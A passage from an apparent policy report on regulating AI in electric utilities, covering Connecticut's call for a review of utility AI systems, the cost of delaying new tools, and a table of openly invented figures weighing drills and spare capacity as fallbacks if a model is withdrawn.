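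Connecticut is at an earlier stage. Keller (2026) reports in Law360 that the attorney general and a ratepayer advocate have urged state regulators to investigate whether AI helps to run electric, gas and water systems. They cite statements by the utility companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that they want details of each system, the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and the outside suppliers. Knowing the suppliers would help show which utilities could be affected if one company withdrew a model. The published accounts don't mention any question about whether a utility could manage without its AI systems.

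Regulators have no standard test in which engineers switch a model off at full load and measure what happens. Idaho National Laboratory, which has a programme for testing AI on the grid, could give them one, though it can't require operators to keep a fallback.

### The case against heavy requirements

Duplicate systems and idle capacity cost money, and customers pay most of it. Strict rules can also delay tools that would make a grid cheaper or safer. CSIS puts the cost of overloaded lines in the United States at over $20 billion a year and argues that weather-based line limits would reduce it. AI could save only part of that total, but even 5% would be worth $1 billion a year. ERCOT expects learned tools to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments, but gives no measurements.

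Delaying a new tool can do more harm than the flaw the delay is meant to guard against. Suppose an accident costing 100 million has a 5% chance of happening each year. A new tool would prevent it, but the tool has a flaw with a 2% chance each year of causing an equally costly accident. Each year of delay then costs an average of 5 million in accidents the tool would have prevented, and saves an average of only 2 million in accidents it would have caused.

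Utilities are already slow to move from pilots to full use. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 84% of organisations took more than a year to do so, up from 66% in 2024. Of those surveyed, 87% said that rules on what utilities may charge customers limit the returns on innovation. National Grid Partners invests in AI start-ups and has an interest in lighter rules. Respondents also blamed a shortage of people with AI skills and the industry's own caution, and looser rules wouldn't change either of these.

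This is a good argument against long approval procedures but a weaker one against fallbacks. An operator that installs a model usually still has the old method, so it can start using the model at once and keep the old method available. CSIS wants faster adoption but also recommends redundant systems, realistic test environments and human oversight of critical decisions, so the disagreement is over how much to spend on these safeguards.

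The case of the flawed dispatcher allows a rough estimate. Removing it in the sixth year cost 16 million, including 7 million for staff, data and software, and risk during the change, and 6 million for capacity. Suppose drills and an up-to-date list of users cost 0.1 million a year and halve the 7 million, while holding spare capacity costs 1 million a year and saves the full 6 million. Suppose also that a sudden removal without spare capacity causes a blackout costing 50 million.

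| Precaution | Cost over five years (millions) | Saving if removal happens (millions) | Worth it if the chance of removal is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills and a list of users | 0.5 | 3.5 | 14% |
| Spare capacity, with time to buy it later | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| Spare capacity, with sudden removal | 5 | 50 | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds more widely. Drills and lists are cheap enough for a regulator to require from any operator that depends on a model. Spare capacity is worth its price mainly where a model could become unavailable overnight and the operator couldn't buy replacement capacity in time. An operator that runs its own model on its own computers faces less of that risk, so requiring the same spare capacity from every operator would waste money.

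Fixed costs, such as a solver and the engineers to maintain it, are hardest for small utilities to afford. NERC's standard lets many operators buy backup control as a service instead of building their own, and small utilities could share a solver in the same way. They would have to check how many customers the service could handle at once, because if a supplier withdrew a popular model, all the utilities that relied on it would need the shared solver on the same day.
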